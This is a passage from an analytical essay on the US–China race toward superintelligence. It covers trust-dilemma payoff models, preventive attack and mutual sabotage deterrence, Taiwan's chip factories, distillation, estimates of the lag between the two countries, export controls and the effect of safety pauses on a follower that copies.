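- China might think it can still win. But then the race is close, and nobody has time to spare for safety.

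The last of these is the most damaging to Aschenbrenner's plan, because a healthy lead takes away China's hope of winning. Good security keeps Chinese spies from stealing American models and shortening the lead, but it also leaves China with one less alternative to an attack.

Supporters of racing can't easily reject the assumptions, since those assumptions are their reason to race. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would bring dominance escapes the trap but also has much less reason to hurry. However, the list leaves out the possibility that China might believe it would lose and still not attack, because the attack could fail or end in nuclear war.

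### Whether both sides would rather hold back

Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. With their illustrative numbers, the United States gets the following payoffs, and China's are the mirror image.

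| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10 | 0 |
| United States races | 2 | 1 |

If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Holding back is therefore better even when trust is low, as long as p is above 1/9, or about 11%.

This result depends almost entirely on the value of racing alone, which Katzke and Futerman set at 2. If it were 8, the United States would need to be at least 33% confident that China wouldn't race. If it were 12, racing would be better whatever China did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman chose a low value because even a country that races alone risks war, loss of control and the end of its democracy.

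Another of their examples shows how the risk of war can change the decision. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which the United States considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. Suppose we add a 15% chance that building leads to an equally bad war. The chance of avoiding both disasters is now 0.9 × 0.85, or about 77%, compared with 80% for holding back. In this example, any risk of war above about 11% makes restraint the better choice.

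Some readers of the paper have replied that commercial rewards could turn the situation back into a prisoner's dilemma. A company may profit from going faster even if its country would be safer going slowly, and the government may not want to stop it. Others think superintelligence might make a country ten times richer without threatening anyone's army. A rival would then have less reason to attack, but the military argument for racing would disappear too.

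The objection that I find hardest to answer on the paper's behalf would be out of place in a history of the atomic bomb.

The Manhattan Project produced nothing usable until it produced a weapon, whereas AI companies sell each improvement as they make it. A rival may therefore see a long series of commercial products, none of which seems worth a war. Governments could also race while denying it. Some readers think the United States and China already do this, and point out that it hasn't led to war. That is weak evidence that racing won't lead to war, because neither country has yet come close to dominating the other.

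### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, a state can't make itself safer without making its rivals less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending, and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI may create both conditions. Rendall and colleagues mention warnings that it could favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons. The same model can also find flaws in American software for engineers to fix or in Chinese software for hackers to exploit, and a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show which it is doing.

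American supporters of a lead usually describe it as a defence of democracy, but the Chinese government may see it very differently. Amodei has written of "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", an allusion to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without an equal. Chinese strategists want "asymmetric strategic stability", in which each power remains vulnerable to the other. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar principle in 1990, when they agreed to give priority to nuclear forces that could survive a first strike. A lead long enough for the United States to disarm China would end this mutual vulnerability.

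Suppose American leaders want a two-year lead only to gain time for alignment. Chinese planners can see the chips, power stations and export controls, but not the intention. They also know the next president may have a different intention.

A longer lead can make the leader less worried about being overtaken, and so more able to slow down, but it can also alarm the follower, which has less hope of catching up in time.

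A small invented example shows how this could lead to an attack. The follower values its independence at 1, and both domination by the leader and nuclear war at 0. If it waits, its chance of being dominated is d. If it attacks the leader's data centres, there is a 20% chance of nuclear war. If war is avoided, the attack has a 50% chance of removing the threat; otherwise the follower still faces the original danger. The choices are worth

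waiting: 1 − d

attacking: 0.8 × (1 − 0.5d).

| Leader's advantage | Follower's chance of being dominated if it waits | Value of waiting | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 10% | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 12 months | 40% | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 24 months | 80% | 0.20 | 0.48 |

Attacking becomes the better choice when d is above 33%. If the leader protects its data centres so well that an attack has only a 20% chance of working, the threshold rises to 56%. In the original example, the threshold rises to 67% if the risk of nuclear war is 50% instead of 20%, or if the follower considers domination half as good as independence. Either change alone is enough. A government that would rather live under American dominance than fight a nuclear war is therefore much less likely to attack.

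Using a lead to pause for safety has mixed effects on the risk of conflict. A six-month pause gives the follower six more months to attack, but it also lets the follower catch up, which gives it less reason to attack. The pause reassures the follower only if the follower knows about it and believes it is real.

### Preventive attack between nuclear powers

States that feared a rival's growing power have sometimes started preventive wars. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about a race to advanced AI, in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. But players in a war game risk much less than real governments do.

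Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that China or the United States would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and officials may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. They also find it hard to imagine either country going to war with another nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless, citing a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash.

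Past attacks on nuclear programmes support this to some extent. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas China and the United States could.

During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, recall that President Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even. Rendall and colleagues think that governments might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if they could see that an intelligence explosion was under way there.

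The doubts about preventive attack are therefore most convincing now, while the danger still seems speculative. They will be less convincing if AI starts to transform weapons research and officials stop dismissing superintelligence as science fiction.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also prevent a race by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because they expect devastating retaliation.

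In their account, a state has two reasons to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence. The rival may keep control of the machine and use it to dominate everyone else, or it may lose control and put everyone in danger. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, in which Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to critics, adds that the risk of losing control would alarm even the rival's allies. If each side expects sabotage, neither gains much by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't count the strategy as a form of racing, because it slows down both sides.

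This works only if states notice a dangerous project in time. One of the paper's authors wrote in a reply that thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research would be a clear warning sign. He expects such a project to take months, long enough for a rival to detect and disrupt it.

There also has to be something to attack. The IAPS review of the debate, by Oscar Delaney, lists what China might do to an American project, from the mildest action to the most severe:

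1. Hack training runs and data centres.
2. Carry out sabotage that is hard to trace, such as hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables.
3. Assassinate leading AI researchers.
4. Destroy data centres and power grids with conventional missiles.
5. Use tactical nuclear weapons against them.
6. Explode nuclear weapons high above the United States, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics across the country.

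The hope is that escalation stops near the beginning of this list. A cyberattack would show that China was serious and leave time to negotiate before anyone fired a missile. China might not even have to damage anything. If it claimed to have hidden malicious code in an American model, the US military might stop trusting that model with important tasks.

But nobody has agreed where escalation would stop. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese government that took this seriously might hesitate over even the first item.

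MAIM also conflicts with Aschenbrenner's most urgent request, to secure the laboratories. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Someone who favours MAIM might therefore want data centres to be far from cities and not too well protected. Limiting their protection would also make theft easier, including by criminals or by states with no interest in stability.

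### The critics and the replies

Wildeford and Delaney argue that sabotage lacks most of what makes nuclear deterrence work. Their comparison builds partly on a commentary by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, and the victim can usually tell who launched it and be almost certain of being able to retaliate. AI progress comes in small steps, and a government could hide some of the work underground or spread it over many sites. A sabotaged company can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere.

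If American developers automate slightly more of their research each month, China may never see a single step that justifies an attack. Amodei said in September 2026 that AI was already speeding up the development of its successors, and no government has publicly called this a reason for sabotage.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states say in advance which projects they would consider dangerous, and revise these limits as the technology changes. Delaney adds that vague limits can deter too. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would. Delaney's point is fair, though vague limits are also easier to cross by accident.

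The threat also has to be credible. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders might think that China was bluffing. The commentary defending the paper responds that a capable state has options much less drastic than destroying a project. Stealing a model narrows the capability gap, so it can serve the same purpose as sabotage.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, argues that deterrence by threat of attack requires a point in AI progress that rivals can detect while they can still stop the development of more dangerous systems. If the dangerous step needs only a few ordinary data centres, there may be no such point. Abecassis, like Wildeford and Delaney, also doubts that governments would have the foresight to consider drastic action in time. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree, and expect national security officials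 to understand the stakes.

Delaney gives rough probabilities for the three steps of the argument:

- 70% that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence;
- 60% that, if so, China will delay American AI by at least six months through attacks;
- 60% that, if both happen, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying these gives about 25% for the whole sequence. The same figures imply a roughly 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China carries out damaging attacks and the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show the risk of relying on sabotage, since he estimates that attacks meant to produce restraint would fail to do so about two times in five.

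Wildeford and Delaney mention that the United States could instead protect its data centres, threaten massive retaliation and keep racing. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than sabotage without clear rules. It would preserve the American lead, but if China decided to act, it would have only the more violent options left.

### Taiwan

A conflict over AI might begin in Taiwan because of its chip factories. China claims the island, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

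Tighter export controls could lengthen the American lead over China while making Taiwan a more attractive target. If the controls cut China off completely from chips made in Taiwan, destroying or blockading the factories there would hurt American AI companies much more than Chinese ones. As long as China receives some of the chips, such as the Nvidia H200s that the United States has allowed it to buy, it has a reason to keep the factories running.

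But attacking the factories would stop a rival only slowly, because American data centres would keep their existing chips, which might be enough for an intelligence explosion that had already begun. The attack would make more sense years earlier, when China would be less certain that superintelligence was coming and less willing to fight over it. China's claim to Taiwan is also much older than the AI race, and a war would endanger far more than the supply of chips.

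A war over Taiwan that started for reasons unrelated to AI could spread to AI data centres. Delaney notes that attacks on data centres in the United States would seem less outlandish once it and China were already fighting.

### When a lead calms and when it provokes

Whether a longer American lead provokes China depends on what Chinese leaders believe about superintelligence, about their own chances and about the United States.

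| What Chinese leaders believe | Likely response to a longer American lead |
|---|---|
| AI will spread through the economy as electricity did | Adopt AI widely and follow at their own pace |
| Superintelligence will be powerful, but China's nuclear deterrent will survive | Strengthen the deterrent, with little reason to attack |
| It will bring dominance, but China can still catch up | Race harder and steal more |
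| It will bring dominance, China can't catch up, and sabotage would work | Attack before the project is finished |
| It will bring dominance, but an attack would fail or lead to nuclear war | Bargain for the best terms available |
| The United States will probably lose control of it | Try to slow the project down, however long the lead |

China's published policy fits the first row best, so the present lead probably causes little fear of conquest. American politicians who insist that whoever wins the race will win everything may be encouraging Chinese leaders to adopt one of the more dangerous beliefs.

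Aschenbrenner's plan depends on the fifth row. China will accept the American offer only if it is convinced that it can't win and that attacking would be worse than accepting. A visible two-year lead can help convince China that it can't win. Whether China sees attacking as worse depends on American retaliation and on how much it trusts the United States to leave it alone after it accepts.

That trust would be hard to create. Delaney suggests that the United States could build its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor that lacks the same rule. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing alignment methods, much as the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union to prevent unauthorised nuclear launches. This could make Chinese systems safer even if Beijing remained suspicious. A promise not to use superintelligence against China would do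 much less to build trust, because once the United States had a decisive advantage, China could no longer punish it for breaking the promise.

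## How rivals catch up at lower cost

Chinese leaders have little reason to fear an American lead that their own companies can close within months. American companies spend far more on AI, yet Chinese models have stayed fairly close behind, partly because any given capability becomes cheaper to reach over time. Followers can also learn from the leader's work, copy or steal its models, and find ways to use the same chips.

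### Cheaper algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. They might choose better training data, or design the model so that only part of it processes each word. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed falls to just over a third in a year.

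Suppose a model costs $900 million to train today and efficiency improves threefold a year. In two years, a follower with $100 million could train an equally good model. But by then the leader could use its $900 million to train a model that would cost $8.1 billion today.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of greater compute efficiency. It lets a growing number of developers reach existing capabilities (the access effect), and it lets the developers who spend the most reach new ones first (the performance effect). A follower can therefore improve steadily without getting closer to the leader. The follower also has to discover or learn the more efficient methods, and wait until the price of reaching a capability falls to what it can afford.

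### DeepSeek and the $5.6 million model

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called V3 and reported that training it had cost $5.576 million. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a version of V3 that it had trained to reason through problems step by step. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and programming tests. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI companies would still need so many expensive chips.

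DeepSeek calculated the $5.576 million figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It used 2,048 Nvidia chips, so the training took about 57 days. The figure covered only V3's final training. DeepSeek's technical report said that it excluded earlier research and experiments, and it also didn't include salaries or the price of the chips. At an assumed $25,000 each, the chips would have cost about $51 million. R1's additional training cost a further $294,000, according to a later DeepSeek estimate.

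Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that American models were not as expensive as many comparisons implied, since Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars. He thought costs normally fell about fourfold a year, and he estimated that V3 trailed the best American models of the previous year by the equivalent of a twofold difference in compute. It would therefore be normal for V3 to cost an eighth as much as those models. If one of them had cost $45 million, V3's $5.6 million would be on trend. Amodei was surprised instead that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected saving.

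Amodei was arguing for stricter export controls at the time, and his twofold adjustment was a rough estimate. But he was right that many people were comparing the cost of one training run with American companies' entire budgets. He also cited reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They consider two Chinese models from the summer of 2026 much more useful, GLM-5.3 from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and Kimi K3 from Moonshot. Both can do many of the programming tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. If the paper is right, American companies have more to fear from these models than from R1, which frightened investors.

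### Learning from the leader's models

Through distillation, a follower trains its model on a stronger model's answers, so it doesn't have to pay experts to write worked examples or discover by trial and error which examples help. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu.

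The follower still needs a model that can learn from the answers. Developers build a model's basic abilities by pre-training it on an enormous amount of text, then refine it in post-training. Distillation mainly helps with post-training. If each of the 200 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens (pieces of words), they would add up to 200 billion tokens, about 1.4% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3. The follower also can't start until it has access to the leader's model, so it can't distil one that the leader uses only internally.

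People disagree about how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's improvement to changes in the model's architecture. The delay of Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, is some evidence for the committees' view. Zhipu had planned to release it in November 2026, and a person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation.

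The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 is weak at hacking. One possible reason is that American models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves a follower with fewer good answers to copy.

Published research gives followers ideas and saves them from dead ends. Sometimes knowing that something works is enough. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 and hid most of its reasoning, but DeepSeek released R1 four months later. The follower still has to work out the details and prepare its own data, and the leading American companies publish much less than they used to.

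An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, saves a follower even more work, because the follower only has to pay to adapt and run it. American companies do this too. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* mentions that Cursor built its programming model on a Chinese open-weight one. But a follower using this approach can start only from models that others have published, and American companies keep their most capable models private.

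### Stolen models and borrowed chips

Theft is the fastest route, but the follower still needs chips to run the stolen model. With an eleventh of the leader's compute, it could run only about an eleventh as many copies, which would be a serious disadvantage in an intelligence explosion, when the copies do the research. The follower might also not know how to build the next version, so it could fall behind again unless it had stolen the training methods too.

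Smuggled and rented chips let a follower train larger models than it otherwise could, though they don't make a model cheaper to train. Anthropic notes that American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres.

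Smuggled chips probably cost more and arrive less predictably than chips from an ordinary supplier, and their owners can't count on the manufacturer for repairs. Rented chips are easier to use because somebody else has already built the data centre. But the follower has to find enough of them in one place, and may have to look again if a government restricts access.

### A simple estimate of the lag

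We can estimate how far behind a follower should be if it relies only on better algorithms and a growing budget. Suppose the leader spends m times as much on compute as the follower, efficiency improves k-fold a year, and both budgets grow g-fold a year. Effective compute, the budget multiplied by efficiency, then grows by a factor of k × g a year for both.

To reach the leader's present level, the follower has to increase its effective compute m-fold. If this takes L years, then

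(k × g)^L = m, so L = ln m / (ln k + ln g).

With m = 11, k = 3 and g = 5, the lag is 2.40 / (1.10 + 1.61) = 0.89 years, or about 10.6 months. The table shows the lag for other values, with budgets still growing fivefold a year.

| Leader's spending compared with the follower's | Lag if efficiency improves 3-fold a year | Lag if efficiency improves 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.1 months | 2.4 months |
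| 5 times | 7.1 months | 5.7 months |
| 11 times | 10.6 months | 8.5 months |
| 30 times | 15.1 months | 12.0 months |

At the slower rate of progress, doubling the ratio of the leader's spending to the follower's adds only about three months to the lead. To lead by two years, the leader would have to spend 225 times as much as the follower, or 900 times as much if efficiency improved sixfold a year.

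This estimate assumes that capability depends only on effective compute and that both sides use equally efficient methods at any moment. The lag would be longer if the leader kept its best methods secret, and shorter if the follower could distil the leader's models.

The estimate also assumes that both budgets grow equally fast. In another scenario, the leader's budget grows fivefold a year, the follower's grows threefold, and efficiency improves threefold. A follower that starts with an eleventh of the leader's budget then needs about 13 months to reach the leader's present level. A year later, the leader is spending 18 times as much as the follower, which now needs about 16 months to reach the leader's level at that time.

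Data from Epoch AI suggest that better algorithms only partly explain how quickly Chinese companies catch up. OpenAI's GPT-5 took an estimated 66 trillion trillion arithmetic operations to train, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, took about an eleventh as many. The two models score 150.0 and 148.2 on Epoch's capability index, a difference well within the margin of error. Algorithmic efficiency gains of three- to sixfold a year would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 1.7 to 2.3 in the time between the two releases, which leaves a factor of five to seven to be explained by something else.

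Distillation could explain part of this, but so could errors in the estimates. Epoch calls its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative. American companies also differ a good deal in how well their models perform for the compute they use. By another speculative estimate, xAI's Grok 4 took more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5, yet it scores lower.

### How large the gap is

Researchers usually measure a lag in months by finding the earliest leading model that did at least as well as the follower's new one and counting the time between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this method to Artificial Analysis's index of difficult tests. It found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier.

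In spring 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro appeared to be only about two months behind.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) focuses on hacking, where a shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag between leading open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In the table, the figures for July's CAISI evaluation come from comparing release dates.

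| Source and date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models with the best models | About 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models in five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight with closed models, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models | About 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
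| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight with closed models on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight with closed models on understanding furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models on hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Most of these gaps are shorter than the 8.5 to 10.6 months we calculated for an 11-fold difference in spending. If efficiency improves threefold a year, we would expect a four-month lag if the leader spent 2.5 times as much, and an eight-month lag if it spent six times as much. Either the difference in spending is smaller than 11-fold, or Chinese developers get considerable help from distillation and other routes.

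### Why the measurements disagree

The measurements by Epoch and AISI compare open-weight models with closed ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese, but Chinese companies don't publish all their models, and Anthropic thinks they are beginning to keep the best ones private. If so, China could be closer to America than its open-weight models suggest. American companies also have unreleased models, which would make the true gap longer.

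The measured gap also depends on the choice of test, because developers can prepare for public tests or accidentally train on the answers. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, finds that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. A correction of that size would bring Epoch's estimate of four months close to CAISI's eight, although Epoch's index doesn't rely only on public tests. The post also warns that some outside companies run open-weight models badly, which could exaggerate the gap.

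CAISI's results show how two models can score almost the same on an easy test even when one is much more capable. CAISI assigns each task a difficulty and rates each model based on which tasks it solved. An extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is rated 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro has a 95% chance of solving an easy task, GPT-5.5 has a 99.6% chance. On a harder task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61% of the time.

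The scores fit this pattern. V4 Pro was within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics competitions. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in a different programming language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the gap between the leading American and Chinese models at only 2.7% as of March, based on ratings from people who compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. The leading models were rated around 1,500, so the gap was about 40 points, which means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run newspaper China Daily, gave a similar figure of around 3% in October and called it the lowest on record.

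We can infer little from these percentages about how far apart the models are in time. The ratings have no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would make the percentages smaller without changing which answers people prefer. People may also ask questions that both models can answer well, which would hide differences in ability.

It is unclear whether the gap is growing. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed. The Decoder reported in May that CAISI's results showed a widening gap overall, while Artificial Analysis's index showed a fairly steady one. The Decoder also suspects CAISI of having a political agenda, which is a reasonable concern about a government body, but CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results.

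A measured lag also doesn't show how long the follower will need to match the leader's newest model, because it measures only how long ago the leader had the follower's current abilities. In July AISI warned that its results did not show whether open-weight models would soon repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

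Later evidence on that point is mixed. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, K3 was still well behind the best American models in July. It completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test with 41 known software flaws, K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. But the House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's report from September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which had appeared five months earlier. The committee concludes that we can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind on hacking.

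Once a capability spreads, it can also be cheap to use. AISI ran the same kind of simulated attack on several models, and a long attempt cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro didn't get as far, but about 70 attempts with it cost the same as one with Opus.

### What export controls do to the gap

Export controls are meant to increase the leader's advantage in compute, m in the formula. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main producer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The difference between the two countries is smaller than that, since Chinese companies can also use Nvidia chips that they have bought, smuggled or rented. The 11-fold American advantage we used as an example in the formula also comes from Anthropic, and is one study's estimate of what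 would happen if the United States tightened its restrictions. It covers each country's whole AI sector, not the budget for a particular model.

The controls used to restrict the sale of chips but not remote access to them, which left a large gap. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close that gap. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* that companies need a licence to supply American chips to a foreign data centre if it gives Chinese customers more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 330 of its newer B200s.

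This limit is low for training a leading model. If each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 750 of them would take more than seven months to train a model with as much compute as Kimi K2.5, and about seven years to train one with GPT-5's estimated compute.

The rule could affect Moonshot most, because it rents its compute and prefers foreign suppliers. An unnamed source told Reuters that the company usually leaves six months between major releases but expects this to become 12 months or more if it loses all foreign compute. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then not appear until around mid-2027. Even if new models were as far behind the frontier at release as earlier ones were, the longer intervals would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, because each model would have more time to become outdated before the next one replaced it. China's overall lag would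 increase by less if other Chinese companies released good models in between.

In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects safeguards against distillation to have an effect sooner than limits on compute, because they hinder post-training and therefore updates to existing models. Limits on compute hinder the large pre-training runs behind new flagships. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. These are forecasts, and some foreign data centres can keep serving Chinese customers without a licence until 17 February 2027. The American government will consider applications case by case.

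### Whether controls slow China or spur it

Critics say the export controls encourage Chinese companies to use chips more efficiently and to develop their own. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025 and argued that they had helped Chinese competitors. Nvidia loses sales because of the controls, but recent events give his argument some support. In November 2026 Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design let the model match others three to four times as large. Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

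Anthropic replies that Chinese efficiency gains have not made up for the lack of chips. Researchers need compute to test new ideas, so a company with fewer chips should discover fewer improvements. This disadvantage would grow if AI systems did more of the research. Anthropic adds that executives at leading Chinese laboratories complain about the shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was.

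Under the lag formula, if controls cut the follower's compute in half, its lag grows by about three months, assuming efficiency improves threefold and budgets grow fivefold a year. If the shortage also makes the follower's methods 1.5 times as efficient as the leader's, the lag grows by only 1.3 months. To cancel the effect of the controls, the follower would have to become twice as efficient as the leader and stay that way. This is difficult if the follower publishes its methods, as DeepSeek did with V3, because American companies can then use them with many more chips.

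The evidence suggests that controls will slow China down over the next year or two. A Chinese laboratory that could easily replace American chips would have little reason to rent them abroad, and one of Reuters' sources says that Moonshot couldn't find enough compute in China to replace what it rents overseas.

The critics may be right about chips in the long run. Huawei is working with Zhipu and DeepSeek to build systems around its own processors. Paul Triolo, a consultant who studies Chinese technology, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. If it can, the export controls will have delayed Chinese companies for a few years but given them a strong reason to switch to a supplier that Washington can't easily cut off.

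## What cheap catch-up does to the case for a lead

In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei imagined a United States two years ahead that might use six months of its lead for safety, though he conceded that even this might not work. If Chinese companies stay about seven months behind American ones, which is near the middle of the recent measurements, a six-month delay would leave the American companies about one month ahead.

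The American lead may be slightly longer than release dates suggest. ChinaTalk adds about two months to it because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. Even so, a six-month stop would cut a nine-month lead to three months.

### Spending chips instead of months

A leader with a short lead can give up compute rather than time. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, and that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead, according to ChinaTalk. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. If American companies moved part of their compute from capability to safety, they would lose

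3.25 × log₂(1 / share of compute they keep for capability) months.

| Share of compute moved to safety | Lead lost |
|---|---|
| 2% | 3 days |
| 25% | 1.3 months |
| 50% | 3.3 months |
| 75% | 6.5 months |

Moving three-quarters of the compute delays the companies about as much as a six-month stop. But that delay stays the same as long as their compute keeps growing at the same rate, whereas a stop adds another month of delay for every month it lasts. The table probably understates the delay from moving compute, because researchers with less compute also discover fewer improvements.

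The first row is close to what American safety laws would cost. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the bills under discussion when it appeared would add about 1% to the cost of training a model, and that the next round might add another 1%. Selling China advanced chips would matter far more. By the post's figures, it could shrink a tenfold American advantage in compute to about twofold, removing roughly 70% of the lead that compute provides. Yet some officials who oppose safety rules for fear of China, including David Sacks, have also wanted to loosen chip controls.

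### How a pause affects a follower that copies

So far we have assumed that China's pace stays the same when the United States slows down. In the 2025 interview, Amodei called the argument that China would then jump ahead "absolutely correct". The argument holds for a follower that does its own research, but one that advances by copying would slow down too, because the leader would be producing less for it to copy.

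In the table, the leader starts seven months ahead, stops for six months and then returns to its normal speed. The independent follower makes a month's worth of progress every month. The wholly dependent follower can do only what the leader could do seven months earlier. The third follower would start 14 months behind on its own, but copying always halves the gap it would otherwise have.

| Time since the pause began | Gap with an independent follower | Gap with a wholly dependent follower | Gap with a follower that copies half the way |
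|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| 6 months (pause ends) | 1 month | 1 month | 4 months |
| 13 months | 1 month | 7 months | 4 months |

The wholly dependent follower keeps gaining during the pause, because it still has seven months of the leader's earlier work to copy. It runs out of work to copy in the seventh month, then stands still for six months until it can start copying what the leader did after the pause. The leader gets its whole lead back, but the lead is shortest just as the leader resumes work on more dangerous systems, when it might most want room for another delay.

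If the pause lasted 12 months, the independent follower would be five months ahead of the leader. The wholly dependent one would catch up but couldn't overtake the leader, and the third would still be a month behind.

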